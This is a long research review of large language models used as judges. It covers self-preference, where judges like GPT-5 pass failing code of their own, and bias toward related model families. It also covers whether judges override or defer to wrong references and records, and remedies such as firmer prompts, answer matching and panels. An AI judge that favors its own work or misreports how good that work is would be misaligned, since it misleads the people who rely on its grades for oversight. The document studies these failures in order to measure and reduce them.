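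GPT-5 was the most accurate judge and had by far the highest ratio. Its programs failed only 337 of the 5,685 tests, and it wrongly passed 128 of those failures. Because these mistakes are rare, they hardly affect its overall accuracy, and they add at most 2.3 percentage points to the pass rate it would report for its own code.

GPT-5's ratio is so large mainly because it almost never overlooked failures by unrelated models. Claude Haiku 4.5 overlooked the same share of its own failures as GPT-5 did, 38.0%, but its ratio is only 1.7 because it also overlooked 22.3% of other models' failures. A judge's ratio therefore rises when it gets better at catching other models' failures, even if it still overlooks the same share of its own.

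A very lenient judge can't have a ratio far above 1, because it already passes most of other models' failures. On IFEval, which checks instructions such as "no commas", Gemma 3 4B passed 98.6% of its own failures and 95.8% of unrelated models' failures. Even if it had passed all of its own, the ratio of the two rates would have been only 1.04. Eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1 on IFEval, but only two were statistically significant: Gemma 3 27B at 1.08 and Qwen3-235B at 1.30. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 is based on seven overlooked failures out of 32, and its confidence interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53.

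GPT-5's failures on LiveCodeBench may also be harder to spot than other models'. Pombal and colleagues checked this by comparing GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests both had failed. The ratio fell to 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1 against gpt-oss-120B and 12.3 against Qwen3-235B. The intervals are wide, but all three stay well above 1, so the difficulty of the tests explains only part of the effect.

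These checks still don't separate favoritism from a repeated mistake. If GPT-5 misread a problem when it wrote the program, it may misread the problem the same way when it grades the program. Another model can fail the same test for a different reason, which GPT-5 would detect. A test like the one by Roytburg and colleagues, restricted to programs with the same error, would help distinguish the two explanations, but Pombal and colleagues didn't run one.

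The repeated mistake explains the results for related models at least as well as favoritism does. GPT-5 had a ratio of 11.9 for code by gpt-oss-120B, another OpenAI model. gpt-oss-120B had a ratio of 9.0 for GPT-5's code and 6.0 for its own. If gpt-oss-120B's leniency depended only on who wrote the code, it should have been most lenient with its own, though GPT-5's errors were probably also harder for it to find.

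### Answers that no program can check

HealthBench has no code to check whether answers meet its criteria, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges as the standard. They calculated how far each judge's score for a model differed from this standard, then subtracted the judge's average difference across all models to remove general leniency. If a judge scores its own answers 5 points too high and all models 2 points too high on average, the shift in its own favor is 3 points.

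On HealthBench, Gemma 3 4B raised its own score the most, by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. Part of that increase is not self-preference, because six other judges also overrated its answers, by 3 to 5 points. GPT-5 raised its own score by 4.6 points, enough to change a close ranking. But five of the twelve judges lowered their own scores, so self-preference on this benchmark seems limited to particular models.

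Newer models show a more uniform pattern. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practicing physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. Bias is the average rank the other seven judges gave an answer minus the rank given by the model that wrote it. For example, if a model ranks its own answer second and the others rank it fourth on average, the bias is +2.

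All eight judges favored their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias appeared with and without a rubric of five criteria, including accuracy and completeness. It was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, when the models judged simulated consultations with patients.

Comparing ranks for the same answer removes differences in quality, as Ansari and colleagues point out, but not differences in standards. A model whose standard is that a good answer lists every dosage will write such answers and rank them highly. The study also can't show that any judge was wrong about a particular answer, because no physician graded the answers and the judges' rankings did not have to follow their rubric scores.

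Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) used human ratings as an outside standard in *Play Favorites*. They collected three ratings for each of 5,364 answers by nine models, on qualities such as completeness and helpfulness. They then estimated how much higher a judge scores its own answer than another model's answer with the same human rating. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own answers, two older Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own too low.

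The effects were small, around 0.02, but most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1, so effects of this size can still change the ranking of models with close scores. However, the human ratings were noisy, and any quality differences they missed would show up as bias.

### Models that resemble the judge

Choosing a judge that isn't among the models under test does less to avoid self-preference if the judge also favors models that resemble it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure of how much more often than chance two models give the same answer, right or wrong. The formula has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but chance agreement depends on how accurate the two models are.

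Suppose two models each answer 60% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the questions, and both would pick the same wrong option on 0.4 × 0.4 × 1/3 = 5.3%. Chance agreement is therefore 41.3%. If they agree on 65%, their similarity is (0.65 − 0.413) / (1 − 0.413), or about 0.40. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

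Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark other models' free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions without reference answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Some of this correlation reflects ability, since capable models resemble capable judges in both being right. After the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the graded model, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

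A judge's preference for its own model family can reverse a ranking. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%. But when Qwen2.5-72B judged the free-text answers, it marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's.

Shared false beliefs are a natural explanation for why judges favor models similar to themselves, because a judge without a reference will tend to pass answers it agrees with. But the evidence is only a correlation, and a shared style could also explain the preference. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. If that continues, a judge from another company will increasingly share the errors it is supposed to catch.

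Related models may also receive favorable treatment when there is no single right answer. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four families of open models choose between answers by models from those families. No judge saw its own output. The figures for two families show why the choice of comparison matters:

| Family under review | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference |
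|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |

Judges supported answers from their own model family more than other judges did, and the difference was the same for both families, averaging 6.7 points across all four judges. Qwen's judge seems much more biased if we look only at how strongly each judge supports its own family, because that ignores the other judges' preference for Qwen's answers. Controlling for blind human judgments of quality didn't reduce the effect, although the human raters agreed on only about two-thirds of the items. Position had a larger influence on individual verdicts, since swapping the order of the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs.

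### Recognition, familiarity or belief

Familiarity seems to explain a good part of this preference for models from the same family. Awuni and colleagues measured the probability each judge assigned to the text of the answers. On average, a judge gave each word or word fragment about twice the probability in an answer from its own family as in one from an unrelated model. When they added this measure to their statistical model, the estimated effect of shared family shrank by 61%. They treat the figure as descriptive, because familiar text may also have other qualities that the judge favors.

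Familiarity doesn't fully explain self-preference in rubric grading. On LiveCodeBench, Pombal and colleagues grouped outputs by how predictable they were to nine open-weight judges. Even in the most predictable quarter, where the comparison is fairest, the judges' self-preference ratio was 1.5.

The same nine judges also labeled each program as their own or not. Their combined ratio was 1.9 for their own programs that they recognized and 0.7 for those they didn't. This fits the recognition account, but the causation could be reversed. A judge may be more likely to label a program as its own if it rates the program as correct, and would then appear to favor the programs it recognizes.

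Chae and colleagues avoided this problem by controlling what the judge was told about authorship. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 and scored one another's selections. Every selection used the same ready-made sentences, so judges couldn't identify a model by its writing style. When the selections had no authorship label, self-preference disappeared once the researchers accounted for selection quality and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between selections. On every criterion, at least 81% of those two judges' ratings fell on two neighboring scores.

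Chae and colleagues had judges score selections matched for quality. Judges scored a selection about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when the prompt attributed it to another language model. The true author made no difference. Judges can therefore favor a text just because they are told it is theirs.

They may not usually do so when the author is hidden. Ansari and colleagues found that revealing model names slightly weakened self-preference, by 0.09 places. A model may fail to identify its own product name, or it may have learned to avoid openly favoring its own company. Labels can't explain the much larger bias in the anonymous rankings.

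### How much is favor to self

Roytburg and colleagues tested mostly older judges and found that roughly seven-eighths of the judges' votes for their own losing answers were errors they would have made no matter who wrote the answers. These judges often couldn't tell which answer was better, and a judge that guesses between two answers will pick its own about half the time. Developers who treated these errors as self-preference would be trying to fix the wrong problem, because hiding who wrote each answer wouldn't make the judge better at grading.

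The proportions are very different for GPT-5 on code. Among tests that both models had failed, it missed its own failures 5 to 12 times as often as the other model's, so more than four-fifths of its errors about its own code were specific to that code. The two results are compatible because an accurate judge makes few errors about other models' work, and most of its remaining errors may be ones it also made as the author.

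Even that share is an upper limit on favoritism, since it includes mistakes that GPT-5 repeated. Only the same-answer comparison by Roytburg and colleagues controls for agreement on the final answer. It found excess self-preference of roughly 8 to 13 points in three large judges and none in the other eight. No comparable test exists for GPT-5 or the models of 2026, so we don't know how much of their self-preference would remain if another model had made the same mistake.

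## When a judge should override its reference, and when it defers too much

Some references are wrong, and a judge that overrides a wrong reference can give a more accurate verdict. Whether overriding is a good policy depends on how often the references are right, how often the judge is right, and whether the person running the test wants truth or agreement with the reference. Judges can also trust supplied material too much. In a November 2026 test on internet standards, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations when given only the documents' titles, dates and abstracts. It caught 1 of 24 when the prompt also contained a record that wrongly listed the cited documents as current.

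### Wrong references and justified overrides

Krumdick and colleagues found 15 faulty references in MT-Bench, some of which give the right answer with invalid reasoning. Other benchmarks contain errors too. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a statistical method from educational testing to look for wrong labels in seven benchmarks, based on the results of 114 models. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had a wrong label. These errors spread because developers often build new benchmarks from old ones.

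Krumdick and colleagues had people edit the expert references so that the final answer was wrong but the style stayed the same. Across the five judges, on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, kappa was 0.69 with the original references, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with the wrong ones. A reference taken at random from another question lowered kappa much less, to 0.50. The judges could apparently ignore a reference that had nothing to do with the question, but were misled by one that gave a wrong answer to it.

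A judge that deferred completely to the wrong references would have failed nearly every response, right or wrong, and its kappa would have been close to zero. The judges did somewhat better, so they must have passed right responses more often than wrong ones. In most of these passes, the judge claimed that the response agreed with the reference when it didn't, rather than deliberately overriding the reference.

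GPT-4o was the only judge that openly overruled the reference, and it did so several times. In one case, the edited reference had swapped the definitions of annuities, which are contracts that pay a regular income, and IRAs, a type of American retirement account. GPT-4o pointed out the error in its explanation and passed an accurate response by Phi-4, although the prompt stated that the reference was always correct.

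That verdict is true, but it counts as an error if the judge is scored on agreement. The human graders in the same study could meet both standards because they were told to grade as if the reference were correct and to record any error they found in a separate notes box. A judge that can return only "correct" or "incorrect" can't do both, so when the reference is wrong it has to give up either consistency or accuracy.

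### Working out which source to trust

Suppose that each question has one right answer. The reference is right with probability r, the judge's own answer is right with probability j, and their errors are independent. If the two disagree, at most one of them is right, and the odds between them are

r(1 − j) to j(1 − r).

The first term is the probability that only the reference is right, and the second is the probability that only the judge is right. If references are right 95% of the time and the judge is right 80% of the time, the first term is 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 and the second is 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04, so the odds are nearly 5 to 1 in favor of the reference. If the judge is right 98% of the time, the terms are 0.019 and 0.049, so the odds are about 2.6 to 1 in favor of the judge. The table shows what this means for 1,000 questions.

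| | Judge right 80% of the time | Judge right 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 760 | 931 |
| Only the reference right | 190 | 19 |
| Only the judge right | 40 | 49 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 1 |

If the first judge always overrode the reference, it would correct the answer key on 40 questions and introduce errors on 190. The second judge would correct 49 and introduce errors on 19. Under these assumptions, a judge should follow whichever source is more accurate.

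Overall accuracy is a crude guide because a judge's accuracy can vary widely by topic. A judge that is right 80% of the time overall may be right 99% of the time about capital cities and 50% of the time about tax law. When it disagrees with the reference, the odds are then about 5 to 1 for the judge on capitals and 19 to 1 for the reference on tax. To take these differences into account, the judge needs calibrated confidence, meaning that the answers it gives with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time.

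The candidate answer can also be evidence. Suppose the questions have four options, and the judge and the candidate model, each right 80% of the time, independently give the same answer, which differs from the reference. The probability that the reference is right and both models picked the same one of the three wrong options is 0.95 × 0.20 × 0.20/3, or about 0.013. The probability that the reference is wrong and both models are right is 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.032. The odds now favor overriding by about 2.5 to 1.

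But this depends on the two models making independent mistakes. If the candidate model always makes the same mistakes as the judge, for example because it is the same model, its agreement adds no evidence, and the odds are still 0.19 to 0.04. Strong models tend to share mistakes, so a judge should give their agreement less weight than in this calculation.

Two audits examined cases where many models agree on an answer that contradicts the key, and their results differed. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) looked at about 1,000 cybersecurity questions on which at least half the models chose the same answer and the key marked it wrong. The key was right on 65.4% of these questions and mislabeled on 23.8%. The check was inconclusive for most of the rest.

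*From Small to Large* (2026) found the reverse for medical questions. It examined 94 questions that all twelve models had missed and on which at least eight had agreed on another answer. An auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, and a second reviewer told to defend the answer key both rejected the key on 59 of them. On 45, the reviewer's own answer matched the one the models had given. The audit relied on language models, which may share the tested models' mistakes, so 59 could be too high. Still, the two results suggest that the same kind of disagreement can be a good reason to override the reference in one dataset and a poor one in another.

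All of this applies only if the aim is truth about the world. If the aim is agreement with the reference, the judge should follow even a reference that is almost certainly wrong, as Lee and colleagues require in their tests. By that standard, the 98% judge would make a mistake every time it overrides the reference, on about 68 of the 1,000 questions, even though it is usually right about the facts.

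### Why a fixed rule of trust fails

*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) studies the same choice in question answering, where models use both supplied facts, called the context, and their own knowledge, and the two sometimes conflict. No model in the study judges another model's answer, so the results apply to judges only by analogy, with the reference in place of the context.

A right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 point, and declining to answer scores 0. A model whose own knowledge is right 80% of the time averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points if it always uses that knowledge. If it always follows the context, its score depends on how often the context is right.

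| Share of contexts that are right | Always follow the context | Always use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Any fixed rule's score is a straight line when plotted against the share of contexts that are right. The best achievable score is a curve that bends upward and never falls below any of these lines, because someone who knows the share can pick the best rule for it. A fixed rule that is best at one share therefore falls behind at some other share, unless it is best at every share, as relying on a model that never makes mistakes would be.

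Pham Van and Tran show that the size of the disagreement between a model and its context doesn't help decide which to trust. Suppose the model is sure of a true answer and the context contains a false one, or the model is sure of the false answer and the context contains the true one. A symmetric measure of disagreement, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions with and without the context, has the same value in both cases, so it can be used to detect a conflict but not to tell which source is right.

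Contrastive decoding illustrates the problem. It compares the probability of each possible next word with and without the context, then boosts the words that the context made more likely. One version, CAD, uses a fixed boost, while another, AdaCAD, boosts more when the two sets of probabilities differ more. AdaCAD therefore pushes the model toward the context most strongly when the context conflicts with the model's own beliefs.

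Pham Van and Tran tested these methods on GRACE, a benchmark they built from Wikidata facts. Each question comes with four versions of the context: one with the right facts, one with a necessary fact missing, one with a false answer in place of the true one, and one with both answers. The model's own knowledge is the same in all four, so any change in its answer comes from the context.

In 267 cases, Llama-3.1-8B could answer the question correctly without help but received a false context. With an ordinary prompt, it gave a wrong answer in 19.9% of them. CAD and AdaCAD, which boost the context's influence on the answer, raised this to 47.9% and 69.7%. All three methods gave the right answer in only 11% to 13% of cases, so the boost mostly turned refusals to answer into wrong answers. When the context was false, AdaCAD's average boost was nearly the same whether the model's own answer was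 right (0.375) or wrong (0.367). But when the context was right, AdaCAD scored higher than any other method.

The researchers' system tries to supply the missing information. The model writes down what it knows about the question as short notes, and a small trained network estimates how likely each note is to be true. The user also sets a figure for how often contexts are right. When Qwen3.5-35B knew the answer but was given a false context, the notes raised its share of right answers from 8.2% to 67.0%. On GRACE as a whole, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen and 35.0 with Llama, compared with 29.4 and 27.5 for the best alternatives. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

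Part of this lead comes from information the other methods didn't have. The system was set to the true share of correct contexts, 25%, and had trained on questions altered in the same way. It did less well on other tests. On ClashEval, where 89% of the documents contained altered facts, the Llama version beat several rivals but scored well below a method that ignored the documents. On yes-or-no questions about housing law, the system scored 2.0 and an ordinary prompt scored 11.4. Qwen's own answers to these questions were wrong 60% of the time, so it often lacked the knowledge to correct a wrong context.

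Above all, a judge needs to know how often its references are right, which it can't learn from any single case. Someone can estimate this rate by checking a sample of references, and a judge could in principle revise the estimate as it sees a source give right or wrong answers.

### Deferring to a record with missing entries

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether judges notice errors that a supplied record misses. They used RFCs, the internet's standards documents, because the publisher keeps an exact list of which document replaced which. The judge reviewed an answer that cited an RFC and had to object if a newer RFC had replaced the cited one by the date in the question.

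In one case, the answer cites RFC 6312, from July 2011, as the document on planning mobile networks for a newer type of internet address. RFC 6342 replaced it in August 2011, with the same title and abstract. The judge sees both documents' titles, dates and abstracts, but the researchers removed any sentence that mentioned the replacement, so the judge has to infer it. An objection counts only if the judge gives the replacement as the reason.

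With a correct record in the prompt, the four judges each caught 47 or 48 of 48 outdated citations. A lookup in the record would have caught them all. The researchers then deleted half the replacements, so the record listed 24 outdated documents as "in force". The table shows how many of the citations to these 24 documents each judge caught with different versions of the prompt.

| Judge | No record | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Labeled an unverified note | With a warning that the record is incomplete |
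|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

With the "in force" record, every judge lost catches and none gained any. In most of the misses, the judge passed the answer without objection. The researchers repeated the test with a second random set of deletions, half of which were also in the first, and every judge again lost catches, with Gemini's falling from 22 to 4.

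We can apply the Bayesian rule to these results. Besides the outdated citations, the test had 144 correct answers, and the record was correct for all of them. Working from the texts alone, GPT-5.5 wrongly judged 9 of these answers outdated. So when it found a problem in the texts that the record didn't show, its reading was right 23 times and the record 9 times. The counts were 23 to 6 for Gemini, 17 to 12 for Claude and 13 to 6 for Gemma. On this set of cases, all four judges would have done better to trust their own reading.

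However, the counts depend on how many entries are missing. If only a tenth as many were missing, GPT-5.5's odds would be about 2 to 9, and it should follow the record. The basic prompt gave the judges no indication that the record was incomplete, and Shah and colleagues accept that trusting the record was defensible.

A warning that supplied that information helped three of the four judges. Gemini recovered nearly all its lost catches, and GPT-5.5 and Claude recovered as many as they had lost, though Claude's improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Gemma recovered few. Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was literally true, made little difference, so a true record can mislead a judge almost as much as a false one.

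The warning also brought back false alarms. In 48 of the correct answers, a newer RFC had updated the cited one without replacing it. GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to 8 of these from the texts alone, to none with the "in force" record and to 8 again with the warning. Gemini's count went from 6 to 0 and back to 6. In Pham Van and Tran's terms, these judges seem to have replaced one fixed rule with another, relying on the texts instead of the record without weighing the two case by case.

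The reply format partly explains why the judges did not report conflicts. When a follow-up added the option to report that the record conflicted with the evidence, Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 citations, Gemma for 3, GPT-5.5 for 2 and Claude for none. Gemini had evidently been passing many answers despite signs of a conflict that it could report when given the option.

The test used only 36 distinct replacements across the two sets of deletions, all from one collection. About two-thirds of the 48 original pairs have nearly identical titles, which makes a replacement easy to guess. When the titles differed, Gemma caught only 2 of 15 outdated citations without a record, and Claude caught 7. In collections where a new document looks nothing like the one it replaces, such as contracts and their amendments, judges might lose much less by deferring.

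### When the reference is one good answer among many

The Bayesian rule assumes that two different answers can't both be right, but two different summaries can be, and a judge can go wrong by following a good reference summary. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* tested how well Gemini 2.5 Flash found factual errors in 632 sentences from news summaries, varying whether it also saw the original article, a reference summary written by a person, or both.

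| Material supplied | Errors caught | Correct sentences flagged as errors | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | about 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

Giving the judge the article made it much more accurate, but adding the reference summary undid most of the improvement. Suppose an article reports that a fire started at 3 a.m. and injured two people, and the reference mentions only the injuries. If a candidate summary gives the time, a judge that compares it with the reference may flag the time as unsupported, even though the article confirms it. The judge given both texts could check such details against the article, yet it behaved more like the judge given only the reference.

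The researchers suggest that comparing two short summaries is easier than finding the relevant passage in an article, but they didn't test this explanation. The drop seems reliable for this judge and dataset, since two repeat runs with the article and reference gave 0.619 and 0.627, but it has not been confirmed with any other judge or dataset.

On factual questions with one right answer, a reference raised the same judge's balanced accuracy from 0.852 to about 0.90, even when the judge already had the relevant background knowledge. So before supplying a reference, it helps to consider whether a good answer could differ from it. Checking the reference for errors isn't enough, because the summaries that misled the judge were correct.

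### What decides between override and deference

GPT-4o rejected most answers that matched a false science reference, while Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted a false record on 23 of 24 documents. No study has tested the possible causes together, but three differences between these cases probably matter.

One factor is how firmly the judge holds its belief. Lee and colleagues found that overrides were most common where models have a lot of stored knowledge, but the judges in the internet standards study seem to have relied less on memory. When the document numbers were hidden in a pilot of that study, Gemini still caught 20 of 24 cases, down from 22, so it was probably inferring the replacements from the texts. A judge may give up an inference from two similar abstracts more easily than a memorized fact, even when the inference is usually right.

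Knowing the answer isn't enough for an override, though. On GRACE, Qwen gave the right answer under a false context in only 8.2% of the cases where it could answer correctly without one. A judge's belief can also influence its verdict when there is nothing to override. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a judge with no reference or background material wrongly flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question, and 20% when it saw only the answer. Seeing the question may have led it to form its own answer and grade against that, but the two prompts were also worded differently.

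The form of the supplied material also matters. A reference answer makes a specific claim, which can look absurd, as when it names an actor as Mowgli's enemy, whereas the words "in force" contain nothing that could look out of place. The wrong references that Krumdick and colleagues used also looked normal, and the judges mostly followed them. Similarly, judges followed plausible swapped references more readily than absurd ones.

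Apparent authority is the third difference, and the evidence for it is more direct because Shah and colleagues changed only the label. When they called the record an unverified note from an automated tool, Gemini's catches rose from 1 to 18 and GPT-5.5's from 9 to 24. But judges don't always follow what the prompt says about a source's reliability. GPT-4o overruled a reference that its prompt described as always correct, and Gemma kept following a record that its prompt described as unverified. Shah and colleagues also cite Kapetanovic and colleagues (2026), who found that judges moved toward earlier scores they were shown, even when told to disregard them.

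For newer judges, deference may be the greater risk. GPT-5 followed nearly all the swapped references that GPT-4o had rejected, and GPT-5.5 missed 14 outdated citations that it had caught without the record. The two tests are too different to establish a trend, but a developer who tests a new judge only for overrides could miss that it defers too much.

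## Prompts, training and scoring procedures that hold a judge to the evidence

A firmer prompt makes a judge override its reference less often, but doesn't stop it entirely. GPT-4o's gap on random swaps in NQ-Open fell from 37.3 to 22.5 points when Lee and colleagues told it to ignore its own knowledge. GPT-5's gap was 2.8 points with the ordinary prompt. Developers can also let a program make part of the decision, add more judges, retrain the judge or change its internal activity. Most of these remedies correct only one kind of mistake, and some add new ones, so it helps to know how a particular judge fails before choosing one.

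### Instructions, examples and reasoning

Lee and colleagues tested four changes to GPT-4o's grading prompt:

- The direct prompt warned that the reference might differ from the judge's knowledge and told the judge not to override it.
- The examples prompt showed correct grading against swapped references.
- The reasoning prompt asked for a few steps of reasoning before the verdict.
- The voting version ran the reasoning prompt several times and took the majority verdict.

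The table shows the gap between accuracy with original and swapped references, in percentage points.

| Prompt | NQ-Open, random | NQ-Open, plausible | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3 | 13.0 | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Direct | 22.5 | 11.2 | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Examples | 33.3 | 15.6 | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
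| Reasoning | 40.3 | 8.1 | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Reasoning with voting | 42.7 | 7.1 | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

The direct prompt cut the gap for random swaps by 30% to 40%, but it never gained more than 2 points for plausible swaps. The worked examples barely narrowed the gap for random swaps and slightly widened it for plausible ones.

Reasoning shrank the gap for plausible swaps on every dataset, but widened it for random swaps on NQ-Open, SciQ and FreshQA. Lee and colleagues argue that a judge that reasons aloud relies more on its own knowledge when the reference is far from the truth, as when it names an actor as Mowgli's enemy. On PopQA, reasoning shrank the gap even for random swaps. This may still fit their explanation, because replacing one person's name with another usually produces a plausible answer.

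The evidence for this explanation is weak. The 50 explanations that Lee and colleagues read all came from random swaps, so they can't show why reasoning helped with plausible swaps. The comparison also includes only gaps, and a prompt that made the judge worse with the original references would shrink the gap too. An obvious next test would be to combine the direct instruction with reasoning, which nobody did.

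A firm instruction adds only a few words to a prompt, and some graders' prompts already include one. The prompt in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), for example, includes the sentence "Do not rely on external knowledge."

Switching to a newer judge may help more than any prompt, though *Task Matters* (2025) suggests that stronger models could make the problem worse. On the 50 examples it checked, GPT-4o leaned toward its own knowledge when its verdicts differed from those of human graders. But the suggestion about stronger models is based on how GPT-5.2 answers questions when the supplied text contradicts its knowledge, not on its verdicts as a judge. GPT-5's small gaps are more direct evidence, and they suggest that stronger models may reduce the problem.

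### Matching answers before calling a judge

To keep a judge from rejecting correct matches, a program can first check whether the candidate answer matches the reference, either exactly or symbolically (so that 1/2 equals 0.5), and call the judge only if it doesn't.

The swapped-reference results suggest how much this could help. Suppose every matching candidate on SciQ contains its reference word for word, so that a program can find it and pass the answer. All the matching answers would then pass, instead of the 14.0% that GPT-4o passes alone. GPT-4o already rejects 85.5% of the contradicting answers, so accuracy with swapped references would rise from 49.8% to about 93%. The same step would raise Qwen-3-4B-think only from 58.3% to 62%, because its main fault is passing answers that contradict the reference.

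Matching can't replace the judge, however. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) checked 141 answers and found that exact matching missed 48 of the 115 correct ones, though it accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Searching for the reference anywhere in the answer reduced the misses to 19 but accepted 2 wrong answers. A search can accept a wrong answer such as "It wasn't Bing Russell" because it contains the reference name. Paraphrases still go to the judge, which can override the reference.

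### Hiding the question

A judge that sees only the attempted answer and the reference answer has less opportunity to work out its own. The grader for FrontierScience-Olympiad, a set of science problems, receives only these two answers and judges whether they are equivalent. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) reproduces its prompt.

No published study appears to have tested hiding the question from a judge on items where the reference conflicts with the judge's own beliefs. The closest evidence comes from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, where showing a judge the question improved neither its detection of errors nor its rate of false alarms. This suggests a judge may lose little when the question is hidden.

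Hiding the question works best when the reference makes sense on its own, as a number or a chemical formula does. It can fail when only the question shows that a shorter answer is complete, as with "San Francisco" for "San Francisco, California". Hiding it would also do little in the test by Lee and colleagues, because the candidate answers are full sentences that reveal the question, such as "Mowgli's main enemy in The Jungle Book is Bing Russell". A developer would first have to extract the name from the sentence, and the extraction can go wrong.

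### Requiring evidence for a departure from the reference

Leaving out references altogether would prevent conflicts, but at a price, since supplying them improved 11 judges by 6.8 points in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026). FactForm, the method that Feng and colleagues developed, keeps the reference and limits when the judge may depart from it. A language model first searches Wikipedia and writes a short note on the facts. It sees only the question, so the candidate answer can't influence the search. The judge then fills in a form, and a program calculates a score from it:

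- An answer that matches the reference scores 1.
- If the answer differs from the reference, it scores 1 if the note supports it and 0 if the note contradicts it.
- If the note doesn't settle the matter, the judge's own knowledge decides, with 0.75 for "correct", 0.5 for "unsure" and 0 for "incorrect".

Other rules cover incomplete answers, and a false statement directly about what the question asks cuts the score to a quarter. The result makes up 90% of the final score, and the judge's estimate of the probability that the answer is right makes up the other 10%.

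Suppose the reference gives the outdated answer "China" for the most populated country, and the judge gives the answer "India" a probability of 0.9. If the note supports India, the score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. Without a useful note, a judge that believes the answer is correct can award only 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.765. An answer supported only by the judge's memory can therefore get partial credit but not full marks. "China" also scores well because it matches the reference, unless the judge records it as a false statement.

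Feng and colleagues compared FactForm with eight older graders on 998 answers, using human labels of factual truth for 400 of them. Their main measure, balanced error, averages the mean score of wrong answers and the mean amount by which right answers fall short of 1. FactForm's balanced error was 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best alternative, a judge that compared each answer with the reference and returned "correct" or "incorrect".

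The improvement came from right answers, which lost an average of 0.082 under FactForm and 0.198 under the simpler judge. FactForm was more lenient with wrong answers (0.073 compared with 0.027) and cost about four times as much per answer ($0.0034 compared with $0.0008).

FactForm suits people who want to judge answers by what is true about the world, and only when their references are doubtful. On answers that the original dataset had marked correct, the simpler judge had a lower balanced error (0.192) than FactForm (0.244). FactForm's advantage also depends on the model. When GPT-6.1 Terra replaced DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the judge, FactForm's balanced error was no lower than the other graders' on the answers they all scored.

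### Calculating the verdict from criterion scores

When a judge grades with a rubric, developers can have it mark each criterion and use ordinary code to calculate the overall result from those marks. Code always follows the rule for combining the marks, which the judges that Pan and colleagues tested without reasoning did not always do.

Code can also check some of the criteria. *VerIF* (2025), a method for training models to follow instructions, checks requirements with code where possible and uses a language model for the rest. Both kinds of check are necessary, and training with the code checks alone gave much worse results.

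None of this corrects a judge that marks a criterion wrongly. Asking the judge for evidence may help a little. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, the judge made 3.36 false complaints per error-free answer, and 2.88 when it had to cite a numbered sentence of the source for each complaint.

### Panels of judges

In a panel, a judge that favors its own text has only one vote among several. Pombal and colleagues tested a majority vote of five judges from different model families on IFEval. The vote was at least as accurate as its members, and it reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. The quality of the judges mattered more than the variety of families.

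Pombal and colleagues also reduced self-preference by removing criteria on which judges often disagreed. This takes little extra work once a panel of judges exists, but it changes what the benchmark measures and may remove the hardest cases. More reasoning effort didn't reduce self-preference on IFEval.

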